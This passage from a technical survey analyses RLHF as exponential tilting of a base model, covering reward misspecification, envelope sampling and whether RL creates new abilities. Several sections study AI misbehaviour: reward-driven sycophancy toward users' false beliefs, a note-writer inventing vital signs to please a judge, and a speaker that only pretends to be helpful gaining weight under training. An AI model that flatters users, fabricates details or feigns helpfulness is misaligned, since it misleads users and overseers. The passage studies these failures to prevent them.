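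Gans's main result is that, under certain conditions on how models learn, training without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good as training with them for every decision problem. For RLHF, when the reward equals the probability that a response is acceptable, tilting always helps if the goal is fixed. But when goals vary between users or over time, a model trained with a small enough KL coefficient does worse than an ideal system that keeps the base model and selects the best response once it knows the goal. This comparison favors the ideal system, which can choose any response the base model might ever give, even one with a surprisal of 30 nats that sampling would practically never find. Gans accepts that building preferences into the model can be better when drawing many samples is too slow or expensive.

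His reward is the probability of being acceptable, not its log, so tilting by it differs from conditioning on acceptability. If one response has a 90% chance of being acceptable and another has a 30% chance, conditioning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 3, while tilting by his reward multiplies them by 1.8 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.1.

#### Doubt about the reward

The posterior over responses also doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward. A Bayesian who fitted a reward model would end up with a range of plausible reward functions, but the tilt uses just one. In the earlier example, the judge gives bb a reward of 4 and the expert would give it 0. Suppose we think each is equally likely to be right. For any policy, the expected objective depends on the reward only through its average, so the best policy tilts by a reward of 2 for bb and answers bb 2.6% of the time.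 A reward known to be 2 would lead to the same policy, so we cannot tell from π* whether the reward was uncertain.

Conditioning on optimality while the reward is uncertain gives a different answer. The likelihood of bb becomes the average of exp(4) and exp(0), which is 27.8, and the posterior probability of bb is 9.3%. Conditioning also raises the probability that the judge is right from 50% to 54%, although nobody has learned anything about the judge. This is the same optimism bias, caused here by uncertainty about the reward instead of by random outcomes, because success is more likely if the generous judge is right. The expected objective avoids this bias, and it is also what KL-regularized training on an averaged reward maximizes.

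Disagreement among people disappears in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one well-known RLHF project and 72% in another, and they think such disagreement makes the idea of a true reward problematic. Suppose two raters agree 72% of the time about a certain pair of responses. This would happen if every rater chose the first response 83% of the time, or if 83% of raters always chose the first and 17% always chose the second. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 1.6 in both cases, and π* is the same, even though in the second case there is no noise and 17% of raters consistently prefer the second response.

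This objection is valid, but it concerns what people read into π* more than the formula itself. A developer who wants to represent doubt about the reward has to do so before tilting.

### When the likelihood is wrong

In statistics, a misspecified likelihood is one that does not match the process that produced the data. A posterior based on it can become very confident in a wrong answer. A flawed reward does the same to π*, and a smaller β makes the effect stronger. Gans splits the reward into αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true quality of a response, s is some irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to like, and α measures how well the reward matches quality. The log-odds between two responses then change by

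$$\frac{\alpha\,(q_1-q_2)+(1-\alpha)\,(s_1-s_2)}{\beta}$$

Reducing β strengthens the preference for whichever response has the higher reward. That is the better response if the quality term is larger, even though part of the reward is spurious. But if the feature term is larger and favours the worse response, reducing β strengthens the preference for that response just as much.

#### Agreeing with the user

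*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the exponential tilt to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing responses to a prompt, and m₀ the average over the responses that correct the user. The tilt multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the base model almost never agrees with a falsehood, agreement stays rare after the tilt unless the ratio is very large.

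When β is large, the tilt favours the group with the higher average reward. When β is smaller, a few very high rewards can reverse this. Suppose half of the base model's responses agree with the user and half correct the user. Of the responses that agree, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5, while every correction has a reward of 0.5. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 2 the tilt reduces agreement from 50% to 46%. At β = 1 it raises agreement to 60%, which a test with a weaker tilt would have missed.

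The paper then traces the bias back to the raters. When the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing response to a correction. This average can favor one kind of response while the majority of choices favors the other. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs and only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward, because the strong preference for the correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for agreement in the other nine.

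The experimenters tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions from existing benchmarks. The user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged a correct one ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer.

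They also tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimization. They sampled N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. They had measured the gap on a different model's responses, which makes the prediction more convincing. A checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned model.

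These results support the mechanism, though the evidence for some steps is indirect. Best-of-N selection differs from the tilted optimum, and comparing two checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the reward. The experiments measured reward models, not the people who trained them, so the explanation for the bias relies on the theory and on earlier studies of raters. On most prompts the reward favoured the correction, and on those prompts optimization made the model more truthful.

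The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from increasing. In the notation used here, the change subtracts β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response when that quantity is positive. In the example above with β = 1, the penalty is 0.41 and returns agreement to exactly 50%. The resulting policy is the closest to π* in KL divergence among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. The correction does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the base model. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the correction experimentally.

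A simpler remedy is a larger β, and Gans recommends a cautious setting when the reward may be flawed. Statisticians similarly give the data a weight below one when they distrust a likelihood. However, a larger β also makes the model learn less from the parts of the reward that are right.

#### Finding the errors before tilting

Dandapanthula and colleagues try to repair the reward instead. An expert labels some outputs, and developers use the labels to correct the automated judge before training against it. Choosing which outputs to label is difficult because the base model rarely produces the outputs that a judge like the one in the toy example overrates.

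Their solution, envelope sampling, finds the highest probability each output could have if the model were tilted by some reward close to the judge's. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one gives the distribution from which to choose outputs for labelling. In practice, they can draw outputs from a model already trained against the judge and discard some, keeping the less probable ones more often. They prove that this distribution minimizes an upper bound on how far the final model falls short of the one that the expert's own rewards would have produced. The proof assumes that the expert's rewards and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge, which they acknowledge one typically cannot verify. The set of nearby rewards is a crude way of representing the doubt that π* leaves out.

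One of their two main experiments also concerns sycophancy. Each question had only two possible answers so that they could compute the tilted optimum exactly. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a belief in a wrong answer, and its error rate was 3.1%. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement. Tilting by the judge's scores at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The experimenters then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every labeled answer. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, but it was 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples, which is lower than before tilting.

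The difference came from the wrong answers, which made up half of the envelope's samples but only about 3% of the base model's. To collect a label for each of the 116 answers, the experimenters needed about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model. Every step except the choice of labels was exact, so a faulty training run cannot explain these results.

The other experiment used a full training pipeline. A Qwen3-4B model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, replaced the expert. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The experimenters then trained the note-writer by direct preference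 optimization. They repeated this with three random seeds.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, judge corrected with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Training against the poorly corrected judge made the notes worse. Envelope sampling prevented this, but the quality score rose only from 0.651 to 0.658, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method avoids harm than that it improves the notes. The scores also came from another language model, because no physicians were available to review thousands of notes.

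## Does the tilted model only reweight what the base model already does?

In the sycophancy experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, tilting made wrong answers far more common, but the base model already gave each of them occasionally. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only ever makes a language model's existing behaviours more common and never adds new ones. Part of that claim is a theorem for the exact optimum, but the theorem rules out very little.

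### What the formula guarantees

Dividing the formula for π* by the base probability gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The right side depends on the response only through its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If the base model writes a correct proof by induction nine times as often as a correct proof by contradiction, and a checker gives both a reward of 1, the ratio is still nine to one under the tilted model. More generally, the mix of responses at each reward level stays the same. If 80% of the base model's responses with a reward of 3 are accurate, then 80% of the tilted model's responses with that reward are accurate too.

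The ratio is also finite, so a response with zero base probability stays at zero, as the proof of the formula required. For a language model, however, the base model's support includes every string the vocabulary can spell, up to the length limit. The model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so every finite score gives a probability above zero.

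Probabilities can be exactly zero in minor cases. Computers round very small numbers to zero, and many people sample with a top-p rule, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover, for example, 95% of the probability at each step and sets the rest to zero. The top-p rule is part of the sampling procedure and doesn't affect π* unless developers build it into π₀.

Having a response in the support therefore means little by itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge that even uniformly random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, though only after an impractical number of attempts. The important quantity is how much reward it takes to make a rare response common.

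### The price of a rare response

Suppose a response has a base probability of e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion, and every other response has the same, lower reward. The tilt multiplies the response's odds by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its reward advantage. The response therefore needs an advantage of about 30β to reach a probability of 50%, and another 4.6β to reach 99%.

At β = 1, that is 30 points of reward. At β = 0.1 it is 3 points, and on the Bradley–Terry scale people prefer a response with a 3-point advantage 95% of the time. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, an advantage of 0.03 would be enough. So a small β lets even slight preferences substantially raise the probability of responses that nobody would ever see by sampling from the base model. If the other responses have different rewards, the advantage is measured from their soft value, which is pulled towards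 the highest rewards among the reasonably common ones.

The probability of a single string can be misleading, though. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token has a base probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, yet it may be a perfectly ordinary sample. If many responses earn the same reward, what counts is their total probability. With a reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and a base success rate of p, the tilted model's success rate is

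$$\pi^*(\text{pass})=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| Base success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | >99.9% |
| 1 in a million | <0.001% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | <0.001% | 0.002% | 33% |

At β = 0.1 the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by 22,026. A task that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts is then solved more than 99% of the time, while one that it solves once in a million is solved only about 2% of the time. No response's probability can grow by more than this factor, because the reward cannot exceed 1. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly because they limit how far training can move the model from its pretrained distribution.

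### New strings, new combinations and new dispositions

People who ask whether training adds something new can mean different things. If they mean text that the base model has never produced, then almost every long response is new, including the base model's own samples.

They may also mean a new combination of familiar steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all ten about once in ten million attempts, a surprisal of about 16 nats. With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, the tilted model solves the problem 0.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05. Someone who had watched the base model fail a few thousand times would reasonably call this a new ability, although the tilted model is an exact reweighting of the base distribution.

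Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the paper their posts come from, that a model that only imitates the writers in its training data has no obvious reason to exceed them. A model that predicts text can go further because, given a suitable condition, it may predict a writer more capable than any it has seen, though it still cannot go beyond what some conceivable human could write.

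Finally, "new" can refer to a disposition, such as a tendency to check one's work, to flatter, or to write in a certain voice. The tilt can change a disposition a great deal even if the reward doesn't measure it.

### Reweighting hidden causes

A language model learns from text by many kinds of author, so we can think of its response to a prompt as coming from one of several hidden causes h, such as different speakers. If P(h|x) is the probability of each cause and π_h is the distribution of responses it produces, then

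$$\pi_0(y|x)=\sum_h P(h|x)\,\pi_h(y|x)$$

Multiplying both sides by exp(r/β)/Z and regrouping gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\sum_h P^*(h|x)\,\frac{\pi_h(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_h(x)},\qquad P^*(h|x)=P(h|x)\,\frac{Z_h(x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z_h is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that cause h would produce. The tilt therefore shifts each speaker's responses toward higher rewards and gives more weight to the speakers whose responses tend to earn high rewards.

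For example, suppose the base model answers a mathematics question in the voice of a careful mathematician 5% of the time and a hurried student 95% of the time. The mathematician is right 60% of the time and the student 2%. After a pass/fail tilt at β = 0.1, the mathematician's share rises to 61%. Suppose also that the mathematician begins by listing assumptions 80% of the time and the student 10%, whether or not the answer is right. This habit then rises from 13.5% of responses to 53%, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

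The formula treats each prompt separately, so rewarding answers to one question does not change the mixture of speakers for any other. A question that never appears in training still gets the mathematician 5% of the time. If one speaker were drawn to answer every question, two correct answers would raise the mathematician's probability to 98%, even on a third question that nobody had graded. KL-regularized training on separate prompts does not target this shared-speaker distribution, but a network that uses the same weights for every prompt may behave somewhat like it.

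### Which condition does the training reach?

Hubinger and colleagues describe a pretrained model as a network of hidden states representing aspects of the world, together with a model of how the world produces the text it receives. They call the second part the "camera". For a language model, it covers everything from what people write to how engineers collect and filter it. When the model conditions on some text, it infers which states of the world would most probably have led to that text and predicts further text from those states.

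In their running example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and one can only condition on what the camera records. Conditioning on an image of the diamond makes it more likely that the diamond is safe, but also that a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. Similarly, if the reward depends on how beautiful people find an image, the model might condition on a more beautiful world, on a particular rater's taste, or on an author who wants the rater's approval. All three can earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the model learns.

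If a helpful speaker and a speaker who pretends to be helpful write the same responses to a prompt, they have the same Z_h in the mixture formula, so the exact optimum leaves their odds where the base model put them. Odds of 100 to 1 in favour of real helpfulness remain 100 to 1. But suppose the pretender's responses earn half a point more reward because the pretender pays closer attention to the rater. At β = 0.1 this multiplies the pretender's odds by 148, and the pretender becomes the more probable of the two. The formula gives these odds exactly. The uncertainty comes from not knowing the base model's hidden causes or their prior probabilities, and from prompts where the two speakers would behave differently and no reward was given.

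A trained network might match the tilted distribution on the training prompts without being a conditioned predictor. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. To predict people, a pretrained model needs machinery for modelling how they pursue goals, and training might use that machinery directly to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the right condition might be complicated to represent, and a goal-directed system that works out at run time what will earn reward might be simpler. They consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think a KL penalty, or mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, would help mainly in the first case, because the network would still need to be able to predict text in general.

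### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it only selects among responses drawn from the base model. A response y can win only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·π₀(y), so best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the earlier formula for its KL divergence from the base model, which is exact when no rewards tie, is otherwise an upper bound.

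For a response with probability e⁻³⁰, the best of 1,000 draws offers a probability of at most e⁻²³, whatever its reward. The tilt has no such limit unless the reward is bounded, since a larger reward advantage or a smaller β can always raise the factor. In the toy example, best-of-18 answers bb about as often as π* does at β = 1, but the rest of the distribution is very different:

| Method | aa | ab | ba | bb | Average reward | KL from π₀ |
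|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt at β = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| Best of 18 | <0.001 | 0.018 | 0.816 | 0.165 | 2.31 | 1.60 |
| Tilt at β ≈ 0.67 | 0.052 | 0.139 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 2.58 | 1.60 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it treats a response that is slightly better than the rest the same as one that is far better. The tilt with the same divergence also uses the size of the difference, and it gets 0.27 more reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* similarly compares by divergence, matching best-of-n with a tilted policy whose KL divergence is at least as large as the bound.

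With a pass/fail reward, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of the n draws passes, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers call this probability pass@k, with k in place of n, and use it to measure what a model can do given many attempts. At β = 0.1, on a problem the base model solves 1% of the time, one attempt by the tilted model is as likely to succeed as 538 attempts by the base model. For very rare successes, one attempt by the tilted model matches about 22,000 by the base model.

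The tilt raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Pass@k increases with the success rate, so on the training prompts the exact optimum's pass@k is at least as high as the base model's for every k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model on those prompts for any k, it has not reached the exact optimum.

### How much the base model can do by itself

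Very few experiments sample from π* itself. Ziegler et al. and Zhao et al. estimated it by reweighting samples, and Dandapanthula et al. computed it exactly. Most of the evidence on new abilities comes from trained networks. Other work tries to get better answers from the base model without further training.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from π₀^α, the tempered base distribution, with no reward term. Their Metropolis–Hastings sampler builds the response in blocks. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and compares the two versions by their weights under π₀^α, corrected for how likely the sampler is to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if its corrected weight is higher. Otherwise it accepts the new version with probability equal to the ratio of the new corrected weight to the old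 one. After several rounds of rewriting, it moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du report accuracy close to that of a GRPO-trained model on mathematics problems (MATH500) and higher than that model's on coding problems (HumanEval). Their samples also stayed diverse. The sampler is slow because it discards much of the text it generates. The method in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) regenerates text mainly around tokens where the model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 75.8% on MATH500 and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler.

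These results show that on some benchmarks the likeliest responses are often correct. They are weak evidence about the tilt, because the method, called power sampling, never uses a reward, and its success depends on how well the base model's probabilities agree with the checker. The agreement seems to be worse on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recent problems from AIME and HMMT, two difficult math competitions for school students. Power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness did consistently better.

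Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar difference with three pairs of base and trained models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base models' accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling, but the trained models were still about 10 points ahead. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the MATH-500 problems within eight attempts using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling, so power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The comparison limited every response to 8,192 tokens, which may have hurt power sampling, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling.

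### Do trained models solve anything the base model cannot?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and their trained counterparts many attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They mostly used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

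A wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had sound solutions for five of six clear cases. These checks support the claim that the base model can solve the problems through sound reasoning.

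Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. They measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model and found them similar in probability to the base model's more probable samples. This check covered 16 responses to each of two problems, so it provides little evidence about rare solutions.

Their main finding is nearly the opposite of what the exact optimum would do. Tilting with a pass/fail reward cannot lower pass@k on any training prompt, but in their runs pass@256 fell while the training-set success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Their main comparison of algorithms used no KL penalty, and without one the optimum would be certain to solve every problem the base model has any chance of solving. When they added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same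 and pass@128 fell much further. At the exact optimum, a coefficient that small would multiply the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰. These training runs therefore lost some of the base model's solutions, which the formula neither predicts nor explains.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the stronger model's written solutions, had a consistently higher pass@k than its base. Distillation brings in text from outside the base model, whereas a pass/fail reward is computed only on the model's own samples.

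*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, supports the same conclusion. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely token, and got right after training. The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. By the pass/fail formula, a success rate of 23.5% becomes more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, so reweighting could account for every one of these gains. However, the study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a larger improvement in formatting.

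#### A few decisive tokens

Zhang and colleagues examined where in a response a trained model's advantage over its base model arises. Their trained Qwen3-4B model solved 19.32% of attempts at 120 AIME problems, compared with 10.00% for the base model. They then had the base model write the responses, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

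Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.23%. With the same opening, using the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.74%, so the trained model's particular choices of token mattered.

The soft Bellman equation predicts that exact tilting can also work through a few tokens. The next-token odds change only where the choice affects the soft value, and many tokens, such as the second half of a word, hardly affect it. But Zhang and colleagues compared two networks without computing any soft values, so their result is only consistent with the formula. The result fits the picture of new combinations fairly well, since the base model could write most of a solution once something else had made a few decisions for it. The mixture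 also kept more variety than the trained model, and with 256 attempts per problem it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

### Evidence for new abilities

Some experiments start from tasks that the base model seems unable to do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of problems with 742 training and 100 test examples. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After training in several stages, it solved all of the test problems.

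This contradicts the idea that pass@128 marks the limit of what training can reach, but it is consistent with the formula. If the starting model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test problems, its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000, but tilting with β = 0.1 would raise a rate of one in 10,000 to 69%. No practical number of attempts can distinguish an impossible task from one with a success rate of one in a billion, so experiments like this cannot show that an ability was absent from the base distribution.

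#### Changing the base model on purpose

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled the starting probability directly. The task was to produce an exact movie quote. They fine-tuned some models to produce it more often and others to avoid it, then trained each with a reward for the exact quote and a small penalty for long responses. They measured the success rate on 10,000 samples. Two of their models show the pattern well:

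| Model | Starting point | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuned on the quote | 14.04% | 98.7% | 465 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Fine-tuned on the quote | 7.96% | 92.5% | 143 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 2.3 |

An exact tilt with a fixed reward and a fixed β would multiply the odds by the same factor from any starting point. In these runs, the factor (last column, calculated from their figures) was much smaller when the quote was rare. This is probably because training uses only sampled responses, so a model that almost never produces the quote is almost never rewarded for it. Models that never produced the quote in 10,000 samples stayed at 0%. The KL divergence in nats therefore understates how hard it is to learn rare behaviour in practice, because it doesn't include the difficulty of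 finding the response.

Clay and colleagues then replaced the pass/fail reward with one that gave partial credit for getting close to the quote, and Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. They repeated the comparison on one AIME problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using another language model to give credit for each of five intermediate results. Over 128 samples, the model solved the problem 3.92% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the pass/fail reward and 92.2% after training with partial credit. Its solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

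In the ten-step example, suppose each correct step earns 0.1 points, so a full solution still earns 1. Partly correct attempts now earn something too and take up much of the probability. At β = 0.1, the tilted model completes all ten steps about 0.01% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the pass/fail reward. Partial credit still helps in training, because a run with a few thousand samples would probably include no response with ten correct steps but many with three or four, which training could build on. Clay and colleagues also made the reward grow exponentially with each step, which shifts the optimum itself towards complete solutions.

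They conclude that a dense enough reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model". The evidence is mixed. A success rate of 3.92% is not vanishing, and a pass/fail tilt at β = 0.1 would raise it to 99.9%. When they first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, the model learned some intermediate steps from partial credit but still never solved the problem. The experiments do show that a failure under a pass/fail reward can come from the search rather than from the base model's limits.

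#### Combining skills

Other studies test whether models learn to chain skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new tree shapes, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

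*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the second depended on the answer to the first. On unseen chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.39% accuracy after this training, compared with 40.27% after training on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.38%, compared with 58.49%.

Other results suggest that the starting model must already know something about combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of two calculations to chains of three to five in models whose supervised training had included some chains of two, but models that had learned only the separate skills did not improve. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

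*OMEGA* (2025) tests several kinds of novelty. Training raised accuracy on polygon-rotation problems by nearly 70 points from 13%, so it could greatly strengthen a single skill. Combining skills worked only when the skills were closely related and training covered both well. On problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. On matrix-rank problems, the base model had done unusually well with the unfamiliar strategy, and training made it worse.

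All of these studies test trained networks on prompts that differ from the ones in training. The exact optimum is defined separately for each prompt from that prompt's rewards, so it can't predict behavior on prompts outside training, which have no rewards. If a network improves on longer chains after training on short ones, the improvement comes from how its weights generalize.

### How shared weights carry changes across prompts

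*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses how training on one response changes the model's behaviour in other contexts. A language model turns each context into a vector of features, and a final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for every token. Rewarding a token in one context changes this matrix, so the token's score also changes in every other context, in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors.

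This overlap is large, with an average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. If two contexts have vectors of equal length and a similarity of 0.61, an update to the final matrix that raises a token's score by 1 in the first raises it by 0.61 in the second, whether or not the token makes sense there. Updates to the earlier layers can distinguish between contexts better.

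Tomihari proves that, if the inner products are never negative, this part of a positive-reward update favours the sampled token most, whatever the context. Since a model mostly samples tokens to which it already gives high probability, training tends to make it more confident. This could explain the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues measured. With a pass/fail reward, the exact tilt would not cause that loss, because it keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged.

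A trained network differs from the exact optimum most plainly when rewards are random. If every response gets a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, all responses have the same average reward, so for any positive β the optimum is the base model itself. When Clay and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model on such rewards with 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had a strong bias towards correct mathematics, improved after they trained it on random rewards for a narrow set of mathematics prompts.
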